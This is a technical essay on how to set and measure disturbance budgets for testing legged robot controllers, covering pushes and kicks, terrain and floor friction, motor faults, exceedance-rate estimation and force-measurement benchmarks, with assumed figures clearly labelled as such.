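One view is that a disturbance budget should include deliberate attacks, because a fall can hurt a bystander. A robot kicked in the chest tends to fall away from the kicker, towards anyone standing behind it. If a 35 kg robot has its centre of mass 0.7 m up, a fall releases about 240 joules. The top of a rigid rod 1.27 m tall that topples from upright is moving at about 6 m/s when it hits the floor, and it could strike a child's head on the way down.

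A second argument for including kicks is that leaving them out would save developers little work. The experts' roundhouse kicks delivered 31 to 39 N·s, and a person who accidentally walks into the robot delivers about 34 N·s. A robot that has to withstand ordinary bumps must already handle an impulse of that size, and its controller cannot distinguish deliberate from accidental contact.

The opposing view is that a robot need not stay upright, as long as it falls without hurting anyone. A determined attacker can always kick again or push harder, so surviving one kick may only delay the fall. Recovery can also be dangerous, because the robot may need one very long step or several quick ones, which could take it into a group of children. A 35 N·s kick puts the capture point of a 35 kg robot about 27 cm away, and this distance grows to about 80 cm by the time a foot lands 0.3 s later.

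Doubling the robot's mass without changing its height halves the Δv from a given kick, but it also doubles the energy released if the robot falls.

A safe fall is difficult to guarantee, however. In the pendulum model, a robot that starts to topple at 1 m/s from upright reaches the floor in about 0.6 s. In that time the controller updates about 30 times, which is enough for the robot to bend its knees and perhaps turn its body, but a small child would hardly have time to move. Bending the knees lets the motors absorb part of the energy on the way down, but it does not help anyone already under the robot.

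The argument from bumps seems decisive for single blows to the trunk with an impulse up to about that of a walking collision. The robot should stay up after those, deliberate or not. This also looks achievable, as all four controllers that Lee and colleagues tested in simulation recovered more than 80% of the time at 49.5 N·s.

The case for requiring the robot to stay up is weaker for stronger shoves, kicks that take away the standing leg, and repeated attacks. The test should still include these, but it should focus mainly on what happens when the robot falls. A tester could place child-sized dummies around the robot, apply the blow, and record which dummies it hits and how hard. A robot that sinks to its knees without touching a dummy should score better than a robot that stays up by stepping on one.

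## Terrain, slips and faults

A kerb, a wet floor or an overheated motor can make a robot fall without anyone touching it. None of these can be measured as an impulse, so the budget needs other measures: millimetres and degrees for terrain, a friction coefficient for the floor, and lost torque or delay for a fault.

### Steps, slopes and gaps

Building codes are a good starting point because they already limit the features that trip people. The International Building Code, the model for most American building rules, limits the riser (the height of one step) on most stairs to 102 to 178 mm. The maximum in English homes is 220 mm. American accessibility rules cap ramps at a slope of 1 in 12 (4.8°) and floor openings at 13 mm.

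Many old buildings have steeper stairs than these, and building codes don't cover obstacles such as a hose across a factory floor. A tester who knows where the robot will work should therefore also survey the site, and use the measured value wherever it is worse than the code's.

NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021) offers terrains such as hurdles, stairs with debris, and crossing slopes covered in sand, gravel or slippery board. For legged robots it adds hills of stacked crates. Two laboratories can build the same hill, which helps with ranking robots, but the crates don't represent any particular site.

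A limit on each feature still leaves the adversary free to combine them. For example, an adversary that can set every riser in a flight of stairs anywhere between 102 and 178 mm may well learn to alternate the two extremes, so that consecutive risers differ by 76 mm. The building code that allows these riser heights also limits the variation within one flight to 9.5 mm, so a robot that fell there would have failed on stairs the code prohibits.

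An extra rule about uniform risers would solve this case, but ten terrain features form 45 pairs, and most pairs have a similar rule, usually unwritten. For example, ramps tend to end in a level landing, and the gap between a train and a platform doesn't occur halfway up a staircase.

Scans of real ground keep combinations of terrain features realistic. *Isaac Lab* can import scanned surfaces as well as generate terrain from a script with adjustable difficulty. *GaussGym* (2025) takes a similar real-to-simulation approach for robots that use cameras to walk. The tester scans the site, cuts the scan into patches along the robot's routes, and lets the adversary choose the patch, starting point and heading. The steepest ramp and the widest gap then appear together only if they do on the site.

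Scanning a site can be quick. In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) steered a Spot quadruped around each new site by remote control while its laser scanner built a 3D map. The robot could start work on its own less than an hour after arrival.

A scan shows the ground on one day only. When Staniaszek and colleagues compared scans from two missions, they found their deliberate changes and some shelving that had moved by accident. A tester could scan several times, or add a short list of movable objects with their real sizes, such as a 30 mm hose.

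Scans also miss how soft the ground is. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) lists deformable ground and feet caught in vegetation among the situations that simulators can't yet reproduce. *GenTe* (2025) includes deformable and fluid ground in its terrain library, but it also warns that the physical properties of real terrain are difficult to simulate. In *ForEnt* (2026), a set of recordings of a quadruped getting stuck in forests, vines hidden under leaf litter caught a leg in mid-swing and unbalanced the robot. For now, a budget that includes undergrowth needs tests on real undergrowth.

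### How much grip a step needs

A foot on the floor carries a force N at right angles to the surface and a force T along it. The foot holds as long as

T ≤ μ × N

where μ is the coefficient of static friction. Once the foot slides, friction usually drops a little, so a slip tends to grow.

The inverted pendulum gives the lowest μ at which a gait can hold. The vertical force equals the robot's weight, mg, and the horizontal force is mg(x − p)/h, so the foot needs a friction coefficient of (x − p)/h. This is largest when the foot lands or leaves the ground, with the body about half a step away. For a step of length s,

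μ needed = s / (2h)

Two of Figure's humanoid robots provide realistic step lengths. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that a Figure 03 walked 348 miles on a treadmill in 1.2 million steps, or 47 cm per step. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the earlier Figure 02 took about as many steps to cover roughly 200 miles in a car factory, or 27 cm per step. With a centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground, the treadmill gait needs a friction coefficient of 0.26 and the factory gait 0.15. These values are for average step lengths, and a robot's longest steps need more friction.

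The table gives rough values for rubber soles and the longest step each floor allows this robot. Real floors vary widely, and a robot's foot may grip better or worse than a shoe.

| Floor | Friction coefficient | Longest step |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, hard | 0.5–0.9 | 0.9 m or more |
| Wet, smooth tile | 0.1–0.4 | 0.18–0.72 m |
| Ice | 0.05–0.15 | 0.09–0.27 m |

The angle of a ramp adds to the angle of the leg, so a 1-in-12 ramp raises the friction coefficient that the treadmill gait needs from 0.26 to 0.35. A damp ramp can therefore cause a fall even when an equally damp corridor doesn't.

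Grip beyond what the gait needs seems to make little difference. *Around the World* (2026) tested a 270 g quadruped with four foot shapes on fibreboard (reported friction coefficient 0.3), polycarbonate (0.4), artificial turf (0.5) and rubber (0.7). With three of the four shapes, the robot followed its commanded speed most closely on fibreboard, the most slippery surface. Each combination of foot and surface had only three runs, so the ranking of surfaces could be partly due to chance.

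Recovery from a push takes much more grip than walking. To stop in one step, the robot has to put its foot on the capture point, v/ω ahead of its centre of mass, which requires a friction coefficient of v/(ωh), or v/√(gh). For example, suppose the 35 kg humanoid has its centre of mass at 0.7 m and its foot lands 0.3 s after the push. After a push of 0.43 m/s, the body is moving at 0.73 m/s when the foot lands, and the required coefficient is 0.28. After the 0.97 m/s collision with a walking person, it is 0.63, which many floors don't provide even when dry. Several shorter steps would need less friction. A push limit is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states the friction of the floor.

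The American tile standard ANSI A326.3 sets a minimum wet dynamic friction coefficient of 0.42 for level indoor floors that people walk on when wet. The test uses a standard rubber slider, so the value doesn't apply directly to a robot's foot. A better method is to press the robot's own foot onto the wet floor with a known weight and pull it sideways. If the foot carries 100 N and starts to slide at 25 N, the friction coefficient μ is 0.25. The disturbance budget should use the lowest reading along the robot's routes, because an average can be much higher than the friction in the most slippery puddle.

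The budget also needs to specify the size of the slippery area. A 30 cm puddle affects one or two steps and gives the controller no time to adapt, while a wet hall affects every step but gives a good controller time to shorten its stride.

Shi and colleagues represented slips and stumbles by forces of up to 15 N on the feet. If two feet of a 50 kg robot share its weight, each carries about 245 N, so losing 15 N of grip is equivalent to a mild slip, with a shortfall of 0.06 in the friction coefficient. A step that needs a coefficient of 0.25 but lands on ice at 0.1 has a shortfall of 0.15, more than twice as large. In a separate trial on a wet whiteboard, the real ANYmal quickly lost its balance with its original controller and reacted much better after retraining against the adversary. To test wet floors, it seems better to lower the friction itself than to apply forces to the feet.

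### Falls in the field

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge produced some of the best field records. In 2019, only two of its eleven teams used legged robots as their main ground vehicles, and neither did very well, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022). By the 2021 final, all top six teams had quadrupeds.

*Mine Tunnel Exploration using Multiple Quadrupedal Robots* (Miller, Cladera and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to explore mine tunnels with legged robots. The team ran 10 to 15 missions in four days with the Vision 60, a quadruped from Ghost Robotics. Every long mission ended when a robot fell on gravel, on a slippery surface or in a dip. One robot walked 240 m, more than 2,000 steps, before it slipped on gravel.

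With steps of about 10 cm and a body perhaps half a metre above the ground, that robot needed a friction coefficient of only 0.1, far less than gravel normally provides. The stones probably rolled or gave way under the foot, which a single coefficient doesn't capture. The robot's route planner rated the ground only by steepness, so it treated gravel and wet metal as being as safe as concrete. A terrain budget in degrees and millimetres has the same weakness. *Deploying COTS Legged Robot Platforms into a Heterogeneous Robot Team* (2021) also reported that legged robots struggled on loose ground. They did best on stairs and in narrow passages, while a tracked robot was more reliable outdoors.

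Later records are much better. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) reports no failures of its walking controller on two ANYmal robots in four 60-minute missions at the challenge's Urban Circuit, a total of at most eight robot-hours. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning* gives Spot's mean time between falls as "hundreds of hours" and reports fewer falls with a newer, partly learned controller. The company's test robots walk more than 2,000 hours a week on stairs and various floors and in simulated weather. If "hundreds of hours" means 200 to 900, the fleet would fall two to ten times a week.

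In the two long deployments that Staniaszek and colleagues describe, Spot walked 28.6 km in 32.5 hours of missions, and the interventions they list include no falls. The absence of falls is consistent with the manufacturer's figure, but the deployments were far too short to confirm it.

An exceedance rate has to use hours of walking rather than calendar hours. In one of the same deployments, at a fusion reactor in Oxfordshire, the robot averaged 140 calendar hours between serious interventions, but it spent most of that time on its dock. It had six such interventions in 19.5 hours of missions, or one every 3¼ hours, so a rate based on calendar hours would make it look about 40 times as reliable as it is.

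The published numbers for humanoids don't give a fall rate. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls on concrete, unpaved roads and other ground, but doesn't give the hours walked. Figure reports more than 1,250 hours for its robot at BMW, without saying how often it fell. Its targets there included zero interventions per shift, but Assembly Magazine noted that the company shared no data on how well the robots met them. The treadmill run is better evidence about wear than about slips, since a treadmill has no puddles and this robot was attached to a power cable.

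None of these records includes slips that a robot recovered from. This is a serious gap, because a fall rate depends on the controller as well as the floor. When Boston Dynamics improves Spot's software, the robot falls less often even though the floors are just as wet. A budget needs the number of slippery patches a robot encounters per hour, whether or not it falls on them.

Robots could collect slip data themselves. Joint angles give the speed of each foot, and a foot that moves while it carries weight is slipping. A few weeks of logs from one site would show how often each foot slides and how far. Boston Dynamics already recreates real falls in simulation and uses them as training or test cases. This works only for falls that a simulator can reproduce, so a tester who relied on these cases would probably miss falls on gravel and in undergrowth.

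### Faults that a worn part can cause

Parts fail in a limited number of ways, and each calls for its own limit:

| Fault | Effect | What to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hot motor or weak battery | less torque available | share of torque left |
| Motor drive switches off | no torque | number of dead joints |
| Gearbox seizes | joint locks in place | number of locked joints |
| Overloaded computer | commands arrive late | longest delay |
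| Belt slips | joint angle off by a constant | size of the error |
| Sensor drops out | reading freezes or disappears | length of the gap |

Several of these occurred in *Around the World*, where researchers dropped or threw their small quadruped 30 times. Six attempts failed. The causes included a motor drive that switched off after a current surge, a battery contact that came loose, and a belt that jumped one tooth and misaligned a leg.

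Reduced torque and delay fit into one formula. If the controller asks for a torque τ_c, the joint delivers

τ(t) = τ_c(t − d), capped at ± c × τ_max

where d is the delay and c is the share of the motor's full torque that remains. A healthy joint has c = 1 and a d close to zero, and a dead one has c = 0.

Suppose a joint can produce 100 N·m, and the robot needs 50 N·m from it for ordinary walking and 90 N·m to recover from a shove. If a fault limits the joint to 70 N·m (c = 0.7), the robot still walks normally but lacks the torque to recover from the shove. A test that applies the fault only during undisturbed walking would miss this.

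An adversary that can set joint torques freely is far stronger than any of these faults. It could drive a knee at full force in the wrong direction and reverse it at the next control step. A software bug or a hacker might do that, so such torques belong in a budget for cyberattacks.

### The 2022 joint attacks

Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, published an early example of a fault budget that lacks a basis in field data. Their adversary multiplied the torque signal of each joint i by a constant:

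τ_i → (1 + δ_i) × τ_i, with |δ_i| ≤ ε

Otomo and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and ran 1,000 simulations at each level. The target was either the four-legged Ant, with eight joints, or the two-legged Humanoid, with seventeen, both standard simulated walkers. Ant's score dropped sharply from ε = 0.3 upwards. Humanoid's score didn't change at any level, which they attribute either to the many falls it experienced in training or to it having fewer feet on the ground.

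This budget is sensible in keeping the factors constant during a run, as Otomo and colleagues expect of a lasting physical failure, and in not letting a joint suddenly reverse. But they name modelling error, noise and physical failure as possible causes without showing that any of these reaches 30% or 50%, let alone at every joint at once.

The direction of the torque changes is an even bigger problem. The strongest attack on Ant mostly increased the torques at the hip and ankle of the leg that did most of the work, which pushed the body upwards too hard and tended to make it fall. Wear and heat weaken a motor, so they can't explain that attack. A motor stronger than its model could, but a tester can rule this out by measuring the motor before the test.

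Shi and colleagues later objected that extreme joint torque failures "are uncommon in real-world settings", and that Ant is a simplified model. They seem right about the size of the attack, but they cite no failure rate either, and being uncommon is a weak reason to leave a fault out. If each of a quadruped's twelve motors failed once in 10,000 hours, an invented figure, one of the twelve would fail every 833 hours on average. That is about as often as Spot may fall for any reason, and a fleet that walks 2,000 hours a week would have two or three motor failures a week.

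### Failure rates that nobody publishes

The invented number is hard to replace with a real one because no maker of legged robots seems to have published failure rates for its motors or sensors. The company Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" at BMW and says the forearm failed most, because of its tight packaging, heat and complexity, but gives no count.

Research teams are more open, though their robots were often prototypes. About half of the missions that Miller and colleagues ran in the mines had a sensor failure. Usually the laser scanner shut down, probably from a power fault, or the tracking camera lost its position completely. According to *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), another team gave its Vision 60 lower priority for two events because of doubts about the electrical system. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports various breakages in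 a third team's early sensor packs but none in the final run, by which time the packs could withstand hard falls. Because reliability can improve so much between versions, a failure rate needs to be reported with the hardware version.

Until fault rates are available, a tester can still decide how many faults to allow at once. With the invented figure, the chance that a second motor fails independently within ten seconds of the first is about three in a million, so one independent fault at a time is a reasonable limit. Faults with a common cause are an exception. For example, a loose battery contact switches off all the joints together.

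### One cold morning

Weather can cause a slip and a fault at the same time. Suppose a delivery robot spends a frosty night in an unheated shed. In the morning, the path outside is icy (μ = 0.1) and the grease in the robot's gearboxes has thickened, so its legs swing more slowly and a recovery step takes 0.4 s to land instead of 0.3 s.

Now give it a gentle push of 0.13 m/s, and let it try to stop in one step. With h at 0.7 m, the pendulum model gives the friction the foot needs:

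| Legs | Friction needed | Dry path (0.6) | Icy path (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, step lands after 0.3 s | 0.08 | holds | holds |
| Cold, step lands after 0.4 s | 0.12 | holds | slips |

The robot passes a test on ice with warm legs and another on a dry path with cold legs. It slips only when its legs are cold and the path is icy, as on a frosty morning.

Treating the two as independent would underestimate how often they occur together, as it would for a shove and the orientation error it causes. If both occur on the same 30 frosty mornings a year, the estimate would be about two and a half days a year instead of 30.

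Water has similar effects. In the *ForEnt* recordings, waterlogged ground dragged on the legs in mid-swing until the robot stalled, and some runs ended when the terrain triggered a safety shutdown of the motors. Dry terrain can also overload motors. In *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021), a tracked robot tumbled down stairs after the load of climbing reset its motor controllers and the flippers holding it in place went slack. Legged robots are vulnerable too, because motor torque is roughly proportional to current and the heat in the windings rises with the square of the current. A climb that takes 1.4 times the usual torque produces about twice the heat, so a motor is most likely to cut out on stairs.

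It therefore makes sense to write this part of the budget as a list of conditions, such as frost, rain, a hot afternoon or a long climb with a full load. Each condition sets the friction, joint limits and sensor errors together, using values measured under it. The adversary picks one condition and stays within its limits for the whole run. For the delivery robot, the frost entry would need measurements, taken on a cold morning, of the pull needed to slide a foot on the icy path and the time a leg takes to swing before the gearboxes warm up.

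## From measurements to a numerical budget

Measurements of bumps and shoves show how hard people can hit a robot. To set a cap, a tester also needs to know how often they hit it that hard. The exceedance rate is the number of disturbances larger than a given size per hour of operation. Larger disturbances are rarer, so a tester can choose a tolerable rate and use the matching size as the cap.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of test methods for automated driving, describes a similar procedure for cars. The tester lists the situations the car will meet, estimates how often each occurs per hour, simulates the car's response, and adds up the expected failures.

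### A warehouse aisle, step by step

Suppose a 35 kg humanoid works 2,000 hours a year in a warehouse aisle that is closed to the public. Nobody seems to have published exceedance rates for such a site, so nearly every number below is assumed. The result illustrates the method and is not a recommended budget.

The first step is to list the sources of disturbance. Here they are people walking into the robot, trolleys, deliberate shoves and forklifts.

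The second step is to estimate how often each type of disturbance occurs and how large it is. We assume that two people pass the robot per hour. If they bump into it as often as pedestrians bumped into each other at Eindhoven station, there are about 9 bumps per 1,000 hours. We also assume that the rate halves with every additional 6 N·s of impulse for bumps and trolleys, and with every additional 15 N·s for shoves.

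The third step is to choose a tolerable rate, and the easiest place to start is injuries. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, works backwards from harm through a chain of probabilities. For the robot, the chain is

injuries = falls × chance that a fall hits someone × chance that the hit injures them

Suppose the operator accepts one injury per million operating hours, and assume a 10% chance that someone is nearby when the robot falls and a 10% chance that the fall injures them. One fall in 100 then causes an injury, so the robot may fall 0.1 times per 1,000 hours. A fleet of 100 such robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would have 20 falls a year and one injury every five years. The chance that someone is nearby must be estimated for robots that have just been pushed. The share of the working day in which someone is nearby would be too low an estimate, because a person who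 bumps into a robot is always nearby.

Half of the 0.1 can go to disturbances beyond the budget, pessimistically assuming that every one of them makes the robot fall. The other half covers falls from disturbances within the budget.

The fourth step is to read off the impulse. If a source causes λ contacts per 1,000 hours, its rate halves every h newton-seconds, and the tester allows r contacts per 1,000 hours beyond the cap, then

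cap = h × log₂(λ / r)

For people walking into the robot, λ/r is 9/0.01 = 900. Reducing λ to r takes almost ten halvings of 6 N·s each, so the cap is 59 N·s.

| Source | Contacts per 1,000 h (assumed) | Rate halves every (assumed) | Allowed beyond cap per 1,000 h (chosen) | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person walks into robot | 9 | 6 N·s | 0.01 | 59 N·s |
| Trolley | 2 | 6 N·s | 0.005 | 52 N·s |
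| Single shove | 0.5 | 15 N·s | 0.015 | 76 N·s |
| Two equal shoves in a row | 0.05 | 15 N·s | 0.01 | 35 N·s each |
| Forklift | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | left out |

The fourth column adds up to 0.05. The robot would not stay up after a forklift collision, so that collision uses up its whole share and belongs in a separate test of how the robot falls.

The caps can be checked against physics. By the collision formula, an 80 kg person would have to be moving at 2.4 m/s to deliver 59 N·s. That is a jogging pace, which seems about right for an event expected once in 100,000 hours. The cap for a single shove is slightly above the 64 N·s estimated for a strong shove on a light robot.

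The cap depends more on how quickly shoves become rarer with size than on how common they are overall. If shoves are twice as common as assumed, the cap rises by one halving step, from 76 to 91 N·s. If their rate halves with every additional 25 N·s instead of every 15, the cap rises to 126 N·s. A tester with limited time should therefore gain more from measuring the size of a few dozen shoves than from counting shoves very accurately.

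The last step is to convert the impulses into limits for the adversary. The durations, locations and gaps in this table are also assumed.

| Disturbance | Impulse | Duration | Average force at the cap | Place | Number per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | up to 59 N·s | 0.05–0.1 s | 590–1,180 N | trunk, hip to shoulder | 1 |
| Trolley | up to 52 N·s | 0.05–0.1 s | 520–1,040 N | legs, 0.1–0.4 m up | 1 |
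| Shove | up to 76 N·s | 0.3–0.7 s | 109–253 N | chest, back, shoulders | 1 |
| Repeated shove | up to 35 N·s each | 0.3–0.7 s | 50–117 N | chest, back, shoulders | 2, at least 1 s apart |

The budget needs to allow only one accidental contact per run, because at 11 contacts per thousand robot-hours, the chance that a second, unrelated one occurs within ten seconds is about one in 33,000. The adversary may choose the direction and timing of each push. A complete budget would also need a row for people leaning on the robot, with a force limit in newtons, and would include the floor conditions and faults measured at the site.

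The pass mark within the budget has to be strict. With about 11.5 contacts and 0.05 allowed falls per 1,000 hours, the robot may fall in only one contact in 230. A controller that recovers from 99% of everyday bumps would fall more than twice as often as allowed.

### How little a quiet log proves

Logging the pushes on a working robot is the obvious way to replace these assumptions. Suppose the log contains no push above 50 N·s in 1,000 hours. If such pushes arrive independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance drops to 5% when λ is 3.0/T, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most about 3 per 1,000 hours.

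That limit is weak. A fleet of 100 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, runs for 200,000 hours a year, so the log is still compatible with up to 600 such pushes a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per 1,000 hours, as the bump cap requires, would take 300,000 hours without a recorded push, or 150 robot-years at that usage.

Choosing a lower confidence level lowers the limit without any new data. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, ISO 21448 does not require a particular level and uses 67% in its example. At 67%, the same 1,000 hours would give a limit of 1.1 pushes per 1,000 hours, or about 220 a year for the fleet.

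Drug researchers call this calculation the rule of three because the limit is 3 divided by the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and how many patients they followed for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, 100 robot hours with no recorded pushes give an upper limit of 30 pushes per 1,000 hours, but the limit is this high only because the log is short, so it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate.

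Published field records don't include the counts needed to estimate how often disturbances occur. Figure, for example, gives no count of bumps for its humanoid's 1,250 hours at BMW. If it had counted bumps and found none above a given size, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such bumps would be 2.4 per 1,000 hours.

### Extending the curve to rare pushes

Small pushes are common enough to count, so a tester could measure those and extrapolate to larger ones. Extreme-value theory provides a method, and Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review its most delicate step. The tester picks a threshold u, keeps only the pushes above it, and looks at the excess x, the amount by which each push exceeds u. For a high enough threshold, and under mild conditions, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

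share of excesses larger than x = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ stretches the curve, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large pushes become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), and the rate halves with each fixed increase in push size, as in the warehouse example. When ξ is positive, very large pushes are more common than in the zero case. When ξ is negative, no push can exceed u − σ/ξ.

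Suppose a log of 1,000 hours contains 25 pushes above 10 N·s, and the fitted scale is 8 N·s (all invented). The tester wants the impulse that pushes exceed only once in 100,000 hours:

| Shape ξ | Impulse exceeded once in 100,000 h |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 42 N·s |
| 0 | 73 N·s |
| 0.2 | 161 N·s |

With 25 pushes, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2, which is too large to distinguish these three shapes. The same data are consistent with a budget of either 42 or 161 N·s.

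A lower threshold would include more pushes, but Belzile and Davison warn that ordinary values then distort the fit to the extreme ones. They review more than 40 ways to choose a threshold and note that analysts often ignore the uncertainty in that choice afterwards. They suggest having at least about 20 values above the threshold.

The method also assumes that the pushes are independent and that conditions stay the same. If one worker shoves the robot three times in a row, those shoves form a single cluster, and the traditional remedy is to keep only the largest. If the warehouse is much busier in December, the tester should fit the December data separately, much as Belzile and Davison use only the summer months of a rainfall record to reduce seasonal differences.

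A more basic failure occurs when the largest disturbances have a different cause from the measured ones. Data from a thousand pedestrian bumps can't be used to estimate how hard a forklift will hit, even if the curve fits them well. The tester should therefore fit each source separately and compare the result with what that source could physically deliver. For a source with a clear maximum, such as people walking, the tester should expect a negative ξ.

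Traffic researchers use the same theory to extrapolate from near misses to crashes (*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, 2026). *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reports that one such analysis agreed with real crash statistics and needed far less driving than waiting for crashes would have, but its estimate depended heavily on how the researchers measured the closeness of a near miss. A robot's near falls could be used to estimate its fall rate in a similar way, but the estimate would apply only to the controller it was running. A budget needs the rate of pushes, which can be used for other controllers too.

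### Measuring pushes with the robot's own sensors

Most of this requires a log of pushes, but many robots have no force sensors in their skin or feet. They can still estimate a push by applying Newton's second law to the whole body. If a 35 kg robot accelerates forwards at 1 m/s², the total horizontal force on it is 35 N. If its feet account for 10 N of that, something else must be pushing it with 25 N.

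*Hold Before You Step* estimates the outside force on a Unitree G1. A motion sensor in the pelvis measures acceleration and rotation, encoders measure the joints, and the currents in the 12 leg motors give estimates of their torques. At each control step, the program solves for the forces at the feet and the remaining outside force together. In simulation, the controller initially treated a horizontal force as a push if it stayed above 25 N for two control steps, or 10 ms.

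The researchers checked the estimator by pushing the standing robot by hand through a load cell, which measures force. Over 71 pushes of 16 to 45 N, the estimate typically lagged the load cell by 29 ms and differed from it by 8.4 N. For a 40 N push lasting half a second, a constant overestimate of 8.4 N would raise the impulse from 20 to about 24 N·s, so the estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a nudge from a hard shove.

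The robot's own arm movements are a bigger problem. When the G1 moved its arms without being touched, the estimate typically peaked at 43 N, well above the 25 N threshold. A warehouse robot moves its arms all day, so most of the "pushes" in its log could be its own movements. Heavier filtering reduced the false peak to 15.7 N but increased the delay to 55 ms. The longer delay is a drawback for balance control but not for logging, so a robot could use a fast estimate for control and a slower one for its records.

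A logger based on this estimator would have other blind spots:

- A person who leans on the robot with 20 N for a second delivers 20 N·s without crossing the threshold.
- The controller treats the slowly changing part of the force as a carried load, using a 0.5 s filter. If this is a simple first-order filter, a logger that recorded only the rest would capture about 54% of a steady 0.69 s shove.
- The method assumes that nothing but the ground touches the legs, so it can't be trusted for a trolley that hits the shins. It also gives only the total outside force and its turning effect, without the place of contact.
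- The load-cell comparison stopped at 45 N. A walking collision of 34 N·s that lasts 0.05 to 0.1 s has an average force of 340 to 680 N.

The last gap would be fairly easy to close. In *Phase-based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Humanoid Walking Stabilization* (2025), experimenters pushed a walking humanoid with a tool fitted with a force sensor. Before deployment, a tester could do the same at several strengths and compare the impulse measured by the tool with the robot's own estimate. The robot should be moving its arms during some of the pushes.

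### Pushes missing from the log

Even with a perfect sensor, the log would be biased, because the hardest pushes are the most likely to make the robot fall and the estimator stops working once the feet leave the ground. If ten pushes exceed 50 N·s, six of them topple the robot, and the analyst discards those six runs as damaged data, the exceedance rate comes out 60% too low. Keeping the runs in full also causes errors, because the robot's impact with the floor would look like an enormous push. The analyst has to keep each run but cut it off as soon as the robot starts to topple.

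Novelty can raise or lower the rate, because in the first weeks some workers may come over to touch the robot and others may keep well clear of it. The tester should compare the first month with later ones and not assume that the early rate will last.

Some contacts are missing from the log because the robot was switched off or the only record is a worker's report. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that patients and doctors report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance explicitly advises against using such reports to decide how common a side effect is.

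The tester can use video from a sample of working hours to estimate how many contacts the robot misses. If the video shows 20 contacts and the robot logged 12 of them, it detected 60%, and the tester can divide the logged rate by 0.6 to correct it. This is best done separately for weak and strong contacts, since the robot probably misses more of the weak ones.

### ThorArena: measured forces in a benchmark

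Some testers have replaced invented loads with measured ones. *ThorArena* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded people doing six tasks: wiping a table, lifting a water container, putting one down, pulling a chair, pushing a chair, and carrying an object with someone else. The person being recorded wore a headset and body trackers, and held the object through hooks with force sensors, one per hand. There were 60 recordings per task, or 360 in total.

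In simulation, a humanoid copies the recorded movement while the simulator applies the recorded forces to its hands. Each controller does every recording once with the forces and once without. Its score depends on E, the average error in the position of its body parts in metres, and on s, the share of the recording it completes:

score = 100 × e^(−E/0.15) × s

A robot that finishes with an average error of 3 cm scores 82. The error counts most when the hand forces are in the top third for that set of recordings.

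| Controller | Score without forces | Score with forces | Share completed with forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor2 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 100% |
| TWIST2 | 81.0 | 73.8 | 94% |
| GMT | 79.3 | 71.1 | 92% |
| SONIC | 78.4 | 70.0 | 96% |

Without forces, all four controllers completed at least 99% of the recordings on average, so their differences in stability appeared only under the measured load. Three controllers completed only 73 to 81% of the hardest task, pushing a chair, probably because a steady horizontal force acts directly against balance. Thor2 came first in every task, but its developers trained it on motion and force data from this collection, which may have given it an advantage.

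*ThorArena* is a good model for how to use recordings, but it covers only forces that a robot meets while doing its own task, which excludes bumps to the trunk, kicks and contact with strangers. The paper doesn't give the forces in newtons, and the researchers chose the six tasks themselves, so the data can't provide an exceedance rate. The recorded force also stays the same when the simulated robot gives way, whereas the force from a real chair would change. All the tests were in simulation.

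The benchmark multiplies the forces by a coefficient, which was either 0 or 1 in these tests. Also testing coefficients of 0.5, 1.5 and 2 would show how much margin each controller has.

### One cap, tiers or a full curve

A single fixed budget gives one result per controller, which is easy to understand and to put in a contract. But the ranking of controllers can depend on where the cap is set. The fall rates below are invented, and the contact rates come from the warehouse example without the forklift.

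| Size of push | Contacts per 1,000 h | Falls with H | Falls with K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 N·s | 10.2 | 0% | 1% |
| 20–40 N·s | 1.1 | 2% | 3% |
| 40–60 N·s | 0.15 | 30% | 10% |
| over 60 N·s | 0.04 | 90% | 40% |

Controller H would do better in a test with 30 N·s pushes, and K would do much better in one with 50 N·s pushes. Multiplying each fall rate by the number of contacts and adding the results gives 0.10 falls per 1,000 hours for H and 0.17 for K, so H is the better choice for this aisle.

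The fall rates in this sum must come from pushes at random moments and from random directions, because an adversary's success rate would greatly overstate how often the robot falls in use. Testers still need a separate curve from the adversary to find out which pushes can cause a fall.

Such reversals happen with real controllers. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared ways of letting a controller adjust the stiffness of a legged robot's joints, using simulated pushes of 50 to 300 N lasting 0.1 s. A version called PJS recovered most often from pushes of up to 150 N, the range used in training, while one called IJS recovered most often from stronger pushes.

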